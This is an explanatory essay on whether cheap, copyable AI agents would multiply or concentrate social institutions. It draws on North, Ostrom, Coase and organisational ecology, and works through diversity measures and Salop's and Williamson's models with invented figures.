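# Would Advanced AI Make Social Institutions More or Less Diverse?

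## What would it mean for institutions to become more or less diverse?

Institutional diversity is the variety of rules and bodies through which people deal with one another, including the different kinds of court, currency, marriage, firm, church and government that exist in one place or across the world. Advanced AI could change that variety considerably, because it may let very many agents (people, AI systems or anything else that pursues goals by acting over time) make contracts and run organisations at low cost. "Advanced AI" means systems that can act as agents over long tasks, such as negotiating a supply contract and then managing it for a year, and that their operators can copy. A firm with an AI system that does legal work can start a thousand more copies as soon as it can pay for the computing, whereas it would have to find or train each additional experienced human lawyer.

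People disagree about whether advanced AI would make institutions more or less diverse. Some argue that if founding and running an institution costs very little, small groups will be able to afford arrangements that suit them, and the kinds of institution will multiply. Others argue that the same fall in cost would reduce diversity, because the largest institution could extend itself to everybody, or a few suppliers could put copies of the same agent into every office. Much of this is a real disagreement about how AI will develop and who will control it. Some of it, though, arises because "more diverse" can mean more institutions, more kinds of institution, or a more even spread of people and resources among the kinds, and a change can increase one of these while reducing another.

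### Institutions, organisations and forms

The economic historian Douglass North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as conventions and norms of behaviour, and the way people enforce both. His earlier article, *Institutions* (North, 1991), lists taboos, customs and traditions among the informal constraints. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, defined institutions more broadly, as the prescriptions people use to organise any repeated and structured interaction, from families and sports leagues to markets and governments. In her account, rules also create positions, such as judge, voter or card dealer, and specify what the holder of each must, may or must not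 do.

Both definitions mention only humans, but AI systems may also come to deal with people and with one another under lasting rules. It is therefore better to define an institution slightly more broadly, as a lasting set of rules and roles that governs how a group of agents deal with one another. Court systems, currencies and marriage laws are all institutions.

North distinguished institutions from organisations. He wrote that if institutions are the rules of the game, organisations are the players. An organisation is a group of people who share a purpose and act under those rules. His examples include political parties, city councils, firms, trade unions, family farms, churches and universities. An institutional form is a kind of institution or organisation, which can have many instances. The cooperative is a form, and a particular dairy cooperative in Denmark is an instance of it.

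The separation matters for any count, because the variety of organisations and the variety of the rules above them need not change together. North observed that the opportunities institutions offer shape which organisations form, so a society whose rules reward piracy will get pirates. But one set of rules can offer many opportunities. A country could keep a single company law for a century while dozens of new kinds of firm appear under it. One kind of firm could also spread across a hundred countries whose laws remain as different as before.

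### Two founding questions

Modern research on the diversity of organisations started from two seemingly opposite questions. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organisations. Their article helped to found organisational ecology, which adapts models from population biology to explain how organisations arise, grow and fail. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell quoted that question and asked instead why there is "such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices".

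Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, an article on DiMaggio and Powell's work, traces the puzzle of why organisations become alike partly to Powell's time as a young teacher, when he repeatedly saw colourfully dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in the muted clothes of business people. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, a field of organisations shows considerable variety while it is young and becomes uniform once it is well established. American college textbook publishing, one of their examples, was diverse early on but came to be dominated by only two models. The abstract of the reprinted paper, DiMaggio and Powell (2000), *The iron cage revisited*, describes a paradox in which rational people make their organisations more and more similar as they try to change them. DiMaggio and Powell called this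 process isomorphism and traced it to coercion, imitation and professional norms.

Heather Haveman and Robert David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, argued that the contrast between the two questions is an illusion. Both concern a single scale, which runs from every organisation being unique to all being identical, and explaining one end requires explaining the other. Researchers still need to find out how much variety there is and what raises or lowers it.

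This seems right when both questions concern the same set of organisations, but often they do not. DiMaggio and Powell compared organisations within an established field, such as publishing. Hannan and Freeman also asked about differences between fields. Both accounts would be correct for a society that gained several new fields every decade while its publishers grew more alike, as did its hospitals.

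The amount of research on each side is also a poor guide to whether institutions are becoming more or less diverse. In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), Jens Beckert complained that thirty years of work influenced by DiMaggio and Powell, among others, had concentrated on isomorphism and overlooked cases where institutions diverge. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell had made nearly the opposite complaint, that even their discipline's standard statistical methods served to explain variation and not its absence.

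### How to measure diversity

Ecologists distinguish several properties that people usually group together as "diversity". Richness is the number of different kinds. Evenness is how equally the members, or the resources, are spread among those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. A country with a hundred kinds of bank has a banking system with high richness. If one kind holds nearly all the deposits, the system is very uneven, and if all hundred are small variations on the joint-stock bank, its disparity is low.

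A family of measures known as Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, combines richness and evenness in one figure. Suppose that each person uses exactly one form for some purpose, say one kind of court, and let pᵢ be the share of people whom form i serves. The Hill number of order q is

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where Σ stands for the sum over all the forms present. The order q sets how much the common forms count relative to the rare ones. Three orders are in general use:

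- Order 0: every form present adds exactly 1 to the sum, whatever its size, so D(0) is simply the richness.
- Order 1: the exponent would require a division by zero, but the formula approaches a limit as q approaches 1. That limit is D(1) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which weights each form in proportion to its share.
- Order 2: D(2) = 1/Σ pᵢ², which gives most of the weight to the common forms. The sum under the fraction bar is the probability that two people picked at random use the same form.

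A Hill number is the number of equally common forms that would have the same measured diversity as the actual mix, which is why it is also called the effective number of kinds. When all the forms are equally common, the Hill number of every order equals the number of forms.

An invented example shows how much measured diversity can differ between orders. At first, 100 forms each serve 1% of people. Later, one form serves 60% of people and 400 small forms serve the remaining 40%, at 0.1% each. At order 1, the sum for the later state is 0.306 for the large form plus 2.763 for the small ones, or about 3.07, so the diversity is exp(3.07), or about 21.5. At order 2, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.0004 = 0.3604, so the diversity is 1/0.3604, or about 2.8.

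| Measure | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (order 0) | 100 | 401 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 100 | 21.5 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Chance that two random people use the same form | 1% | 36% |

Diversity has quadrupled if we count kinds but almost vanished if we measure it at order 2, and both results are correct. Any answer about how AI will affect institutional diversity likewise depends on the measure, and is hard to assess if the measure is not stated.

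The choice of measure should depend on the reason for asking. If the worry is that a society might need a tested alternative when its main institution fails, richness is informative because it counts even a form that serves one person in a thousand, which others can copy. Order 2 is better suited to asking what rules people actually live under. Order 1 falls between the two and has no equally simple interpretation.

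As long as one form serves 60% of people, as in the example, the order-2 effective number cannot exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, however many small forms share the rest. Order 1 has no such ceiling, but about 18,600 equally small forms would have to divide the remaining 40% before the effective number returned to 100. In a population of eight billion, each would then serve about 170,000 people. Anyone who predicts that AI will lead to one giant institution and a great many tiny ones is therefore predicting that richness will rise and, on most plausible figures, that the effective number will fall.

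These measures do not include the number of institutions, because that number can grow without any increase in diversity. If AI systems founded a million new cooperatives, all of the same kind and serving people who already belonged to cooperatives, the figures in the table would not change.

The effective number also depends on what the pᵢ are shares of. They could be shares of people, money, transactions or agents in general, and AI agents might dominate a count of all agents. Suppose that AI agents outnumber people nine to one and all work under a single form, while people are spread evenly over 100 other forms. The effective number at order 2 is then 100 if we count only people, but about 1.2 if we count all agents. Which count is better depends partly on whether the rules that govern AI agents matter for the agents' own sake or only for their effects on people.

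Disparity needs an extra ingredient. One approach assigns to each pair of forms a distance dᵢⱼ, from 0 for identical forms to 1 for forms with nothing in common, and then computes

D = 1/(1 − Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ)

with the sum running over all pairs. If every two different forms lie at distance 1, this is just the order-2 number. If the 100 equally common forms of the example lie at distance 0.1 from one another, the result is about 1.1. A hundred near-copies count for little more than one kind.

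The distances are hard to determine. Ostrom cites a list by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf of five features in which the national institutions of developed Western countries differ. A state is unitary or federal, and parliamentary or presidential. It has two parties or several, and they compete or share power. Its interest groups are either many and independent or organised into formal bargaining with the government. The distance between two countries could be the share of these features on which they differ. That would give federalism the same weight as the number of parties, which is convenient but has no theoretical basis.

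### Where one form ends and the next begins

Every measure above assumes that somebody has already sorted institutions into kinds, and the results depend heavily on how finely they are sorted. Scharpf's list has five features with two settings each, which allows 32 combinations and so up to 32 forms of national government. Ostrom used the list to argue that adding the features peculiar to a policy area, such as banking or education, makes the possible combinations so numerous that researchers will seldom find the same one in many cases. Twenty features with two settings each give more than a million combinations. Richness can therefore range from one, if the description is coarse enough to put every country in the same form, to nearly the number of countries, if the description is that detailed.

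Everyday shopping raises the same puzzle. A shopper in a Western supermarket takes goods off the shelf and pays the marked price. In the household section of an open bazaar in Asia or Africa, Ostrom noted, vendors would be astounded if a customer bought something without making several counteroffers. An observer could classify these as two institutions or as two local versions of one institution, the market, and either classification fits the facts.

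Institutions also sit inside other institutions. Officials make the rules of the road, for example, while following rules about how they deliberate and decide. As Ostrom put it, a whole system at one level is part of a system at another. If a city rewrites its parking regulations, an analyst could count that as a new institution, as a small change within traffic law, or, in a study of constitutions, as no change at all. The analyst has to choose a level before counting and keep to it, or a switch between levels will look like a change in the institutions themselves.

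In *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms*, Greta Hsu and Michael Hannan (2005) reported little agreement among researchers on how to define an organisational form. They found that many studies use industry categories, treating car makers, banks or art museums as forms. Others pick out groups within an industry, such as microbreweries or craft unions, and a few follow forms that cut across industries, such as the worker cooperative. A count that mixes these approaches would add together categories of very different breadth.

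Hsu and Hannan proposed that a form is a named category to which some audience applies standards of membership. The audience might be customers, investors, regulators or the organisation's own members, and an organisation that violates their standards loses support. On this definition, many similar firms do not necessarily make up a form. Hsu and Hannan cite research on the makers of disk arrays, a kind of computer storage. Most of these firms came from other industries and kept their old identities, and outsiders never developed clear expectations of what a disk-array maker should be.

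This definition is useful because it is based on distinctions people act on, but it also makes the count depend on language. Hsu and Hannan describe experiments in which English speakers, who have separate words for blue and green, exaggerated the difference between colours near the boundary, while speakers of Tarahumara, a Mexican language without that pair of words, did not. Other experiments suggest that a shared label makes the things under it seem more alike. A society that starts naming more things may therefore appear to gain kinds of organisation faster than it does. With AI, a count of named categories could also be too low, because agents might settle into lasting arrangements among themselves that no human audience has noticed or named.

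Some measurement error comes from incomplete records. Hsu and Hannan report that careful archival searches often turn up hundreds of organisations that published lists miss, and that the hard-to-find ones often differ substantially from the visible ones. Such gaps affect richness most, because it gives a form with ten members the same weight as one with ten million, while the order-2 number would hardly change.

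### Within a society or between societies

A count also needs a boundary. In an article excerpted in Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations*, Hannan and Freeman write that the analyst should first choose a system, usually defined by geography, political borders or markets. A population of organisations is then all those inside the boundary that share a form. Analysts who choose different boundaries can disagree about whether diversity is rising even when they agree on the forms and the measure.

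If ten societies of equal size each have ten equally common forms, and no two societies share a form, the effective number of forms is 10 within each society and 100 worldwide. Suppose the societies then borrow from one another and discard many forms, until all ten have the same 30, again equally common. The effective number within each society triples to 30, while the worldwide number falls from 100 to 30. With Hill numbers, when societies are the same size and equally diverse, as they are here, the worldwide effective number equals the effective number within a society times the effective number of distinct societies. The number of distinct societies has fallen from ten to one because all ten now have the same forms.

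North's sketch of early history mostly describes differences between societies. Tribes in different environments developed different languages and explanations of the world, which they handed down as customs, taboos and myths, and over time they grew into increasingly different civilisations. North does not say how many institutional forms any one tribe had to choose from, and the number may have been small. If AI made every known form of contract, association and court available everywhere, most people would probably have more institutions to choose from than their parents did, but the differences between countries could still shrink.

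## How could large numbers of cheap agents multiply the kinds of institutions?

The argument that AI would multiply the kinds of institutions is that it would make them cheaper to set up and run. People now have to design the rules, run the body that applies them and deal with anyone who breaks them. AI agents may do this work for much less money, so small groups that now share rules with a much larger public could afford their own. Because these groups want different things, they would choose different rules.

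Suppose thirty fishmongers want their own scheme for settling disputes over late deliveries, with same-day decisions because fish spoils. If the people who draft the rules, hear the cases and chase payments cost £60,000 a year, each fishmonger pays £2,000. That is probably more than the disputes are worth, so they make do with the ordinary courts. If AI agents did the work for £600 a year, each fishmonger would pay £20, and the scheme might be worth having.

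### Coase and the cost of making agreements

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic account of how such costs shape organisations. Economists of the 1930s mostly described an economy in which prices coordinate production. Workers, for example, move into trades that offer better pay. But in *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that a worker usually moves between departments of a firm because a manager told him to. If prices can coordinate production, why do firms exist at all?

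His answer was that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions, within limits, for pay. This is especially useful when the employer does not yet know exactly what work to ask for. Coase also explained why one big firm does not carry out all production. Organising has its own costs, and managers make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm.

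Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), lists the costs of using a market: discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting and settling disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. They affect much more than firms, because people will not make an exchange that costs more to arrange than they would gain from it. The fishmongers' scheme fails for this reason when only human labour is available.

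Coase's theory does not by itself imply that cheaper transactions lead to more variety. In a note to the 1937 article, he observed that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work within a firm. If the telephone lowers the first cost more than the second, firms become smaller, and if it lowers the second more, they become larger. AI agents could bargain with outside suppliers, but they could also coordinate a firm's own departments, so they could make firms either smaller or larger. Even if firms shrank, there would be more firms but not necessarily more kinds of firm.

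Some institutions also exist because transaction costs are high. Coase's example was money, which saves a trader from having to find someone who has what he wants and also wants what he has. If agents could easily arrange long chains of barter, this reason for using money would weaken, though others would remain. Lower transaction costs could therefore make some existing institutions unnecessary while making new ones practical.

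### What agents might do to transaction costs

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed economic treatment of AI agents and transaction costs in *The Coasean Singularity*. They expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically, but regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Their case is strongest for search and bargaining. An agent can request many quotes at once and read every review. People often settle a negotiation early because their time is valuable, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can run many negotiations in parallel and continue them for months. For example, it might start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

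Agents could also make it easier to find out what people want. An agent can work from a description in ordinary language and notice patterns that its user has not put into words. If someone looking for a house keeps choosing places that have large windows and are near parks, the agent could ask whether light and greenery matter to them.

This could bring into use some institutional forms that now exist mostly on paper. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a labour market it would work as follows:

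1. Each job seeker applies to their favourite employer.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its vacancies, and rejects the others.
3. Those it has rejected apply to their next choice, and employers again keep the best of everyone they now have.
4. The process ends when nobody has a further application to make.

No job seeker and employer would then both prefer each other to their current matches. Job seekers also gain nothing by lying about their preferences. But everybody has to rank many options, which is tiring, and Shahidi and colleagues think this has kept such systems rare. Most job and dating platforms use simple recommendations instead. If agents could write the rankings, many more markets could adopt the algorithm. This is a better example than cheaper shopping of a new kind of institution becoming practical, because the rules of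 the market change.

The case is weaker for contract enforcement and identity checks. Shahidi and colleagues state that agents lower the cost of enforcing contracts, but they give little detail beyond saying that an agent can monitor whether the other side follows through. Much of their discussion of identity concerns problems that agents would create, since one person could use them to pose as thousands of people. They consider remedies such as iris scans, digital government identity and reputations tied to a verified person. These gaps matter to the argument about institutions because the fishmongers' scheme is of little use if a merchant who loses a case can ignore the decision or reappear under another name.

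They also expect agents to create some new costs. If applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and have to spend more on screening them. When agents compare prices, firms may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

The same congestion could affect institutions. If anyone can set up a respectable-looking arbitration service in an afternoon, people who need one will have to sift through many more of them. Congestion also leads people to make new rules. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms may charge for each post, and they describe a system from Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, that lets website owners charge AI agents for visits.

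Some enthusiasts expect bargaining between AI agents to replace general rules altogether. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of vans on a residential street. At present a council either closes the street to vehicles or lets residents breathe the fumes, because nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. AI agents could instead negotiate a fee for each van, to be paid to the residents. This would produce many agreements, and their terms could differ from street to street, but they might all be the same kind of institution, the negotiated fee. If negotiated fees displaced bans, permits and time limits, there would be fewer kinds of institutions.

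### A model of variety

*Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods* (Salop, 1979) presents a simple economic model of firms that sell competing brands. Applied to institutions, the model can illustrate which costs have to fall for variety to increase and how those costs interact, but it cannot forecast how many kinds of institution there will be.

In a simple model, L users are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, and each user's position represents the rules he or she would like best. The circle also has n institutions, each with different rules, spaced 1/n apart. Each institution costs a fixed F per year to run, plus c per user. A user at distance x from an institution pays its fee p and also loses tx because its rules do not quite fit. Barro (2024), in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, notes that distance in such models can represent any difference that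 makes people prefer one seller to another.

Suppose that one institution charges p while its neighbours charge p′. A user between two institutions is indifferent when

p + tx = p′ + t(1/n − x), so x = (p′ − p + t/n)/(2t)

The institution attracts users up to this distance on both sides, or 2xL people in all. Its yearly surplus is therefore

(p − c) × L(p′ − p + t/n)/t − F

It chooses the fee that makes this surplus as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero, and then setting p equal to p′ because all the institutions are in the same position, gives p = c + t/n. Each institution then serves L/n users and earns t/n from each above the running cost, so its surplus is tL/n² − F. New institutions appear as long as the surplus is positive. They stop when it reaches zero, which happens at

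n = √(tL/F)

Because of the square root, cutting the fixed cost a hundredfold produces only ten times as many institutions. The table below uses invented figures for a population of one million.

| | Fixed cost F | Cost of poor fit t | Institutions n | Users of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | £1,000,000 | £100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| AI cuts the fixed cost | £10,000 | £100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| AI also cuts the cost of poor fit | £10,000 | £1 | 10 | 100,000 |

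The last row shows what happens if AI lets one large institution adapt to each user. For example, a national court might offer same-day hearings to fishmongers and telephone hearings to people who live far away. A cut in t then cancels the effect of an equal cut in F, and the number of institutions returns to ten.

People could still end up with rules that suit them much better, even if the number of institutions did not increase. The average user is at distance 1/(4n) from the nearest institution, so the average cost of poor fit falls from £2.50 in the first row to 25 pence in the middle row and 2.5 pence in the last. Whether variety increases depends on whether AI lowers the fixed cost proportionally more than the cost of poor fit. There is reason to expect both to fall. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents will encourage firms to offer more customised products, which would reduce t.

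The running cost c does not appear in the formula for n. If AI mainly lowers the cost of handling each additional case, in this model fees fall but the number of institutions stays the same. A forecast that agents will make institutions "cheap" is therefore too vague, because lowering fixed costs has a different effect from lowering the cost per user.

The effect of a larger population also depends on what the newcomers want. If they have the same range of tastes as everybody else, the number of institutions (n) grows with the square root of the number of users (L), so four times as many users support twice as many institutions. In Barro's version, a bigger city means a longer circle with the same spacing between sellers, so the number of sellers grows in proportion to the circle's length. Adding a billion AI agents with needs that nobody had before would be like lengthening the circle, whereas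 a billion copies with identical needs would all be at one point on it, and a single institution could suit them all.

Even when the number of institutions rises, the new ones fill gaps between old ones. The measure of diversity that includes disparity reflects this. Suppose institutions on opposite sides of the circle count as wholly different (distance 1) and nearer ones as proportionally less so. The average distance between two randomly chosen users' institutions is then 0.5 with either 10 or 100 institutions, so the measure is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, in both cases. The effective number of kinds has risen tenfold, but the institutions cover the same range of differences.

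More variety is not always better. In Salop's model, the best number of firms for society is the one that minimises the sum of fixed costs and the costs of poor fit. Free entry leads to twice that number, because a new firm gains partly by taking customers from its neighbours.

Unlike users in the model, people usually cannot choose which criminal court will try them. A currency also becomes more useful as more people accept it, whereas a user in the model does not care how many others make the same choice. The model fits best where people can choose freely and gain little from choosing the same as others, as with clubs, private schools or some kinds of arbitration.

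### Would advanced AI consist of many agents?

The agents discussed so far work for people who want new institutions. Agents might also need institutions to deal with one another. How many kinds of institutions this would add depends on whether advanced AI turns out to be one very capable system or many specialised ones.

Several recent papers argue for the second possibility. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability alone. To write a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends, then assemble the results itself.

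Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. The argument holds even if a single general model is possible, as long as using it for everything would be wasteful. They add that the network of agents will stay sparse if agents remain costly to deploy, and could grow very quickly if common standards make it easy to connect them.

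Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single, all-encompassing machine mind is almost certainly wrong. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence, such as those that followed language and writing, came from new ways of organising many minds. They expect eight billion people to deal with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They think developers should put as much effort into "agent institutions" as into the agents, and they want these institutions to have well-defined roles for AI systems. A courtroom works because it has such roles, those of judge, attorney and jury, which different people can fill. For example, a labour department's AI might have the role of auditing a company's hiring algorithm.

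Part of their evidence is that some AI models produce something like a debate between different points of view when they reason through a hard problem. This is weak support for a world of many institutions, because a debate inside one model needs no lasting rules between separate parties and ends when the model has answered the question.

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that diverse groups of AI agents would make better discoveries than one superintelligent agent. They cite research on peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, but a few researchers continued to pursue the idea, and it proved correct. Singer and Garzino Demo think groups of AI agents could also continue to pursue rival ideas, without the personal friction that disagreement causes among people. Copies of one model could supply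 some of this diversity if they had different instructions, but agents that differ in training data or basic design are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Despite its title, the paper is mainly a recommendation. Singer and Garzino Demo complain that AI companies still concentrate on building single models and that the standard tests rank models individually. Their argument is about research and may not apply to routine work such as paying invoices, where diverse approaches would bring few benefits.

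If the many-agents view is right, AI systems are more likely to need institutions, but it is less clear that they will need many kinds. The arrangements that Singer and Garzino Demo propose resemble juries, research laboratories and funding agencies, all of which people already have. The courtroom roles that Evans and colleagues describe are useful because one template can serve any number of participants. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents may be copies of a single model and that one coordinating agent could deal directly with all the others, which would reduce the need for layers of management. They also expect common communication standards to make the network possible, so its agents might all follow the same basic rules.

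Differences in what agents are allowed to do could add more variety. An earlier paper led by Tomašev, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), describes agent economies that people design and others that emerge without a plan. Either type can be sealed off from the human economy or open to it. High-risk industries might require agents to prove themselves in a sealed economy first, while low-risk ones might not. An economy in which agents control hospital equipment would probably need different rules from one in which they book restaurants.

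Even a single general system would not remove the need for institutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that such a system would still have to deal with people and less capable agents, and that these dealings would require their own forms of governance. But if one system did most of the work that millions of separate agents would otherwise do, fewer parties would need rules between them.

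### What stays scarce when labour is cheap

The founders of an institution often need legal permission more than they need labour, which the argument for proliferation assumes is the main cost. Coase stressed in his 1991 lecture that people trade rights to do things, and that the legal system establishes those rights. Thirty fishmongers can agree to use a private arbitrator, but they cannot give that arbitrator the power to imprison a debtor, even if an AI agent could draft the rules cheaply. A group that wants its own marriage law or criminal court would also need legal permission.

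Where the law allows private rules, cheap agents could have a large effect. Stock exchanges already have what Coase called a private law, which sets out what members may trade, when they may trade and how they must settle. He thought scattered retailers with very different interests would struggle to establish such a system. Agents that could negotiate with thousands of shops at once might overcome that difficulty. The law also influences which kinds of institutions are worth having. In 1937, Coase noted that a tax on sales between firms, but not on transfers inside a firm, would encourage firms to form or grow. Private companies can block outside agents too, as online platforms now do with lawsuits and terms of service.

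Agents may work cheaply, but people also need to trust their work. A merchant who has never heard of the fishmongers' scheme has no reason to accept its decisions. Low start-up costs make this worse, because a founder who has spent only £600 can abandon the scheme after one dishonest ruling and start another. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes trust as "becoming the bottleneck to collective flourishing". ARIA hopes that new cryptography and secure hardware will let agents prove that they have kept an agreement without revealing private data. It acknowledges that the cryptography is not yet practical for many uses, and that secure hardware is practical but offers weaker guarantees. ARIA has nearly £50 million for the programme and is planning a physical test site where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy and sell real products.

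Members' attention may be harder to replace than labour or trust. A post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem accepts that agents could lower many transaction costs, but argues that the effort of specifying what one wants and monitoring the results would then become the main constraint. People often discover their preferences only by seeing what happens, so they cannot give an agent complete instructions at the start. Shahidi and colleagues similarly contrast selling a house, where the owner mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with buying one, where dozens of things matter. Choosing an institution's rules is more like buying a house. An agent can suggest rules and ask good questions, but members who never check the answers will not know whether the rules suit them.

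Groups that want different things may also not end up with very different institutions. Most agreements involve another party, who may prefer uniform rules. A merchant who supplies forty trades would not want to follow forty sets of rules, so the trades might settle for common rules that suit none of them perfectly. AI weakens this objection, since the merchant's own agents could follow all forty sets at little cost. A more serious objection is that one large institution could adapt to everyone, giving each group what it wants without any new institutions.

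Salop's model can include the obstacles founders face as parts of the fixed cost that cheap labour does not reduce. In the earlier example, the fixed cost F was £1 million and there were ten institutions. Suppose that £900,000 of this is for labour that AI can do for almost nothing, while the other £100,000 covers obtaining permission, building a reputation and the founding members' own time. The fixed cost then falls to about £100,000, and the number of institutions rises to about 32. To reach 100, founders would have to cut the remaining costs by nine-tenths.

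## How could the same agents concentrate institutions?

Cheap agents would help large institutions as well as small ones. They might make a disputes scheme for thirty fishmongers affordable, but they might also let the national courts hear every case about a late fish delivery on the day it arose. There are four separate arguments that large institutions would gain more. Firms could copy an improvement from one agent to all their others. Leaders with more faithful subordinates could control larger organisations. A ruling institution staffed by AI might never lose power. And a few companies own the best models and much of the computing that everybody else would need.

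### Copying improvements

In Coase's account, managers' mistakes help limit the size of firms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that many such limits come from human nature and may not apply to AI. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather do less work. Agents could exchange information almost instantly, and developers could try to design them not to shirk.

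Hadfield and Koh argue that a firm's costs could also fall as it grows. Agents produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve them. Human workers learn on the job too, but when one lawyer finds a quicker way to check a lease, each of her colleagues has to learn it separately. A firm that uses copies of one agent can give an improvement to all of them at once.

Suppose an improvement costs £1 million to develop and saves £1 per contract. A firm that handles ten million contracts a year would gain £9 million in the first year, while a firm that handles 100,000 would lose £900,000. The large firm can then cut its fees, attract more contracts and pay for further improvements. In Salop's model, this would count as a rise in the fixed cost of staying in business, which reduces the number of institutions.

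Firms might also spread into new industries, because an agent trained in one field may do well in another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model of freely merging and splitting firms in which the economy shifts suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms, each working in many industries, once the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls far enough. In an earlier version of their chapter, they added that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

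The argument about costs depends on agents continuing to improve as they get more data from the same kind of work. If an agent learns almost nothing from its ten-millionth contract, a medium-sized firm can catch up.

A different objection draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who know their own circumstances. A fishmonger, unlike head office, knows which customers will accept mackerel when there is no cod. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) use this idea to argue that AI will break up large firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law and software. Keeping every internal procedure up to date is expensive in these fields, and an outside specialist can spread the expense over many clients. They think firms may consolidate instead where knowledge is stable or equipment is costly.

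Klein and Wieczorek also argue that common standards make it cheaper to use many specialists. Linking each of 100 suppliers separately to every other would mean maintaining 4,950 connections, while a shared standard would need only 100. The saving lasts only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers who worked on it, and nobody yet knows whether it will. Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of system.

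Hayek's point is a better argument for local decisions than for small firms. A large firm could put a copy of its agent in every fish shop and let each copy decide what to stock. The outside specialists are a stronger objection, because they let a small firm buy the improvements without joining a large one. But then the specialists, or the companies that build their models, would grow instead. Klein and Wieczorek accept that a few model developers may take most of that market.

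### Control over larger organisations

The leader of a very large organisation has to work through intermediaries, who misunderstand some instructions and neglect others. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that this loss of control limits how large firms can become. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl had become recognisably a cat after eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's version.

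Suppose each subordinate carries out a fraction a of a superior's intentions. In a hierarchy with n levels, an instruction passes down n − 1 times, so the bottom level carries out a^(n−1) of the original intention. With seven levels, that is 53% if a is 90%, and 94% if a is 99%.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out Williamson's formula for the firm's surplus. In a slightly simplified form, it is

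(P − r)(as)^(n−1) − w·sⁿ/(s − b)

Here P is the price of a unit of output, r is the cost of its materials, w is a production worker's wage and s is the number of subordinates per manager. Managers earn b times as much as the people directly below them. Each extra level multiplies the wage bill by s but output by only a × s, so wages eventually exceed revenue.

The table uses invented figures. Each manager has ten subordinates and earns twice as much as each of them. A production worker earns £20,000 and, if instructions arrive intact, makes goods worth £40,000 after the cost of materials.

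| Share of intentions kept at each handover | Most profitable number of handovers | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 9 | 1,000,000,000 |

At 99% fidelity, the most profitable number of handovers is 46, which would require 10⁴⁶ workers. No such firm could exist. The model assumes that the price stays the same however much the firm sells, but in practice the firm would run out of customers or computing first. Still, the table shows how sensitive size is to fidelity. If AI agents carried out instructions even slightly more faithfully than people do, loss of control might stop being the main limit on the size of organisations.

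Some evidence suggests that human firms do face this limit on size. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found that the disadvantages of size reduced growth and profits, while economies of scale increased them.

A newer model separates two ways in which AI could improve. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers in the firm is

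m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

where y is the average coordination ability of its members. At y = 0.75 the best size is 6 workers, at 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y reaches 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

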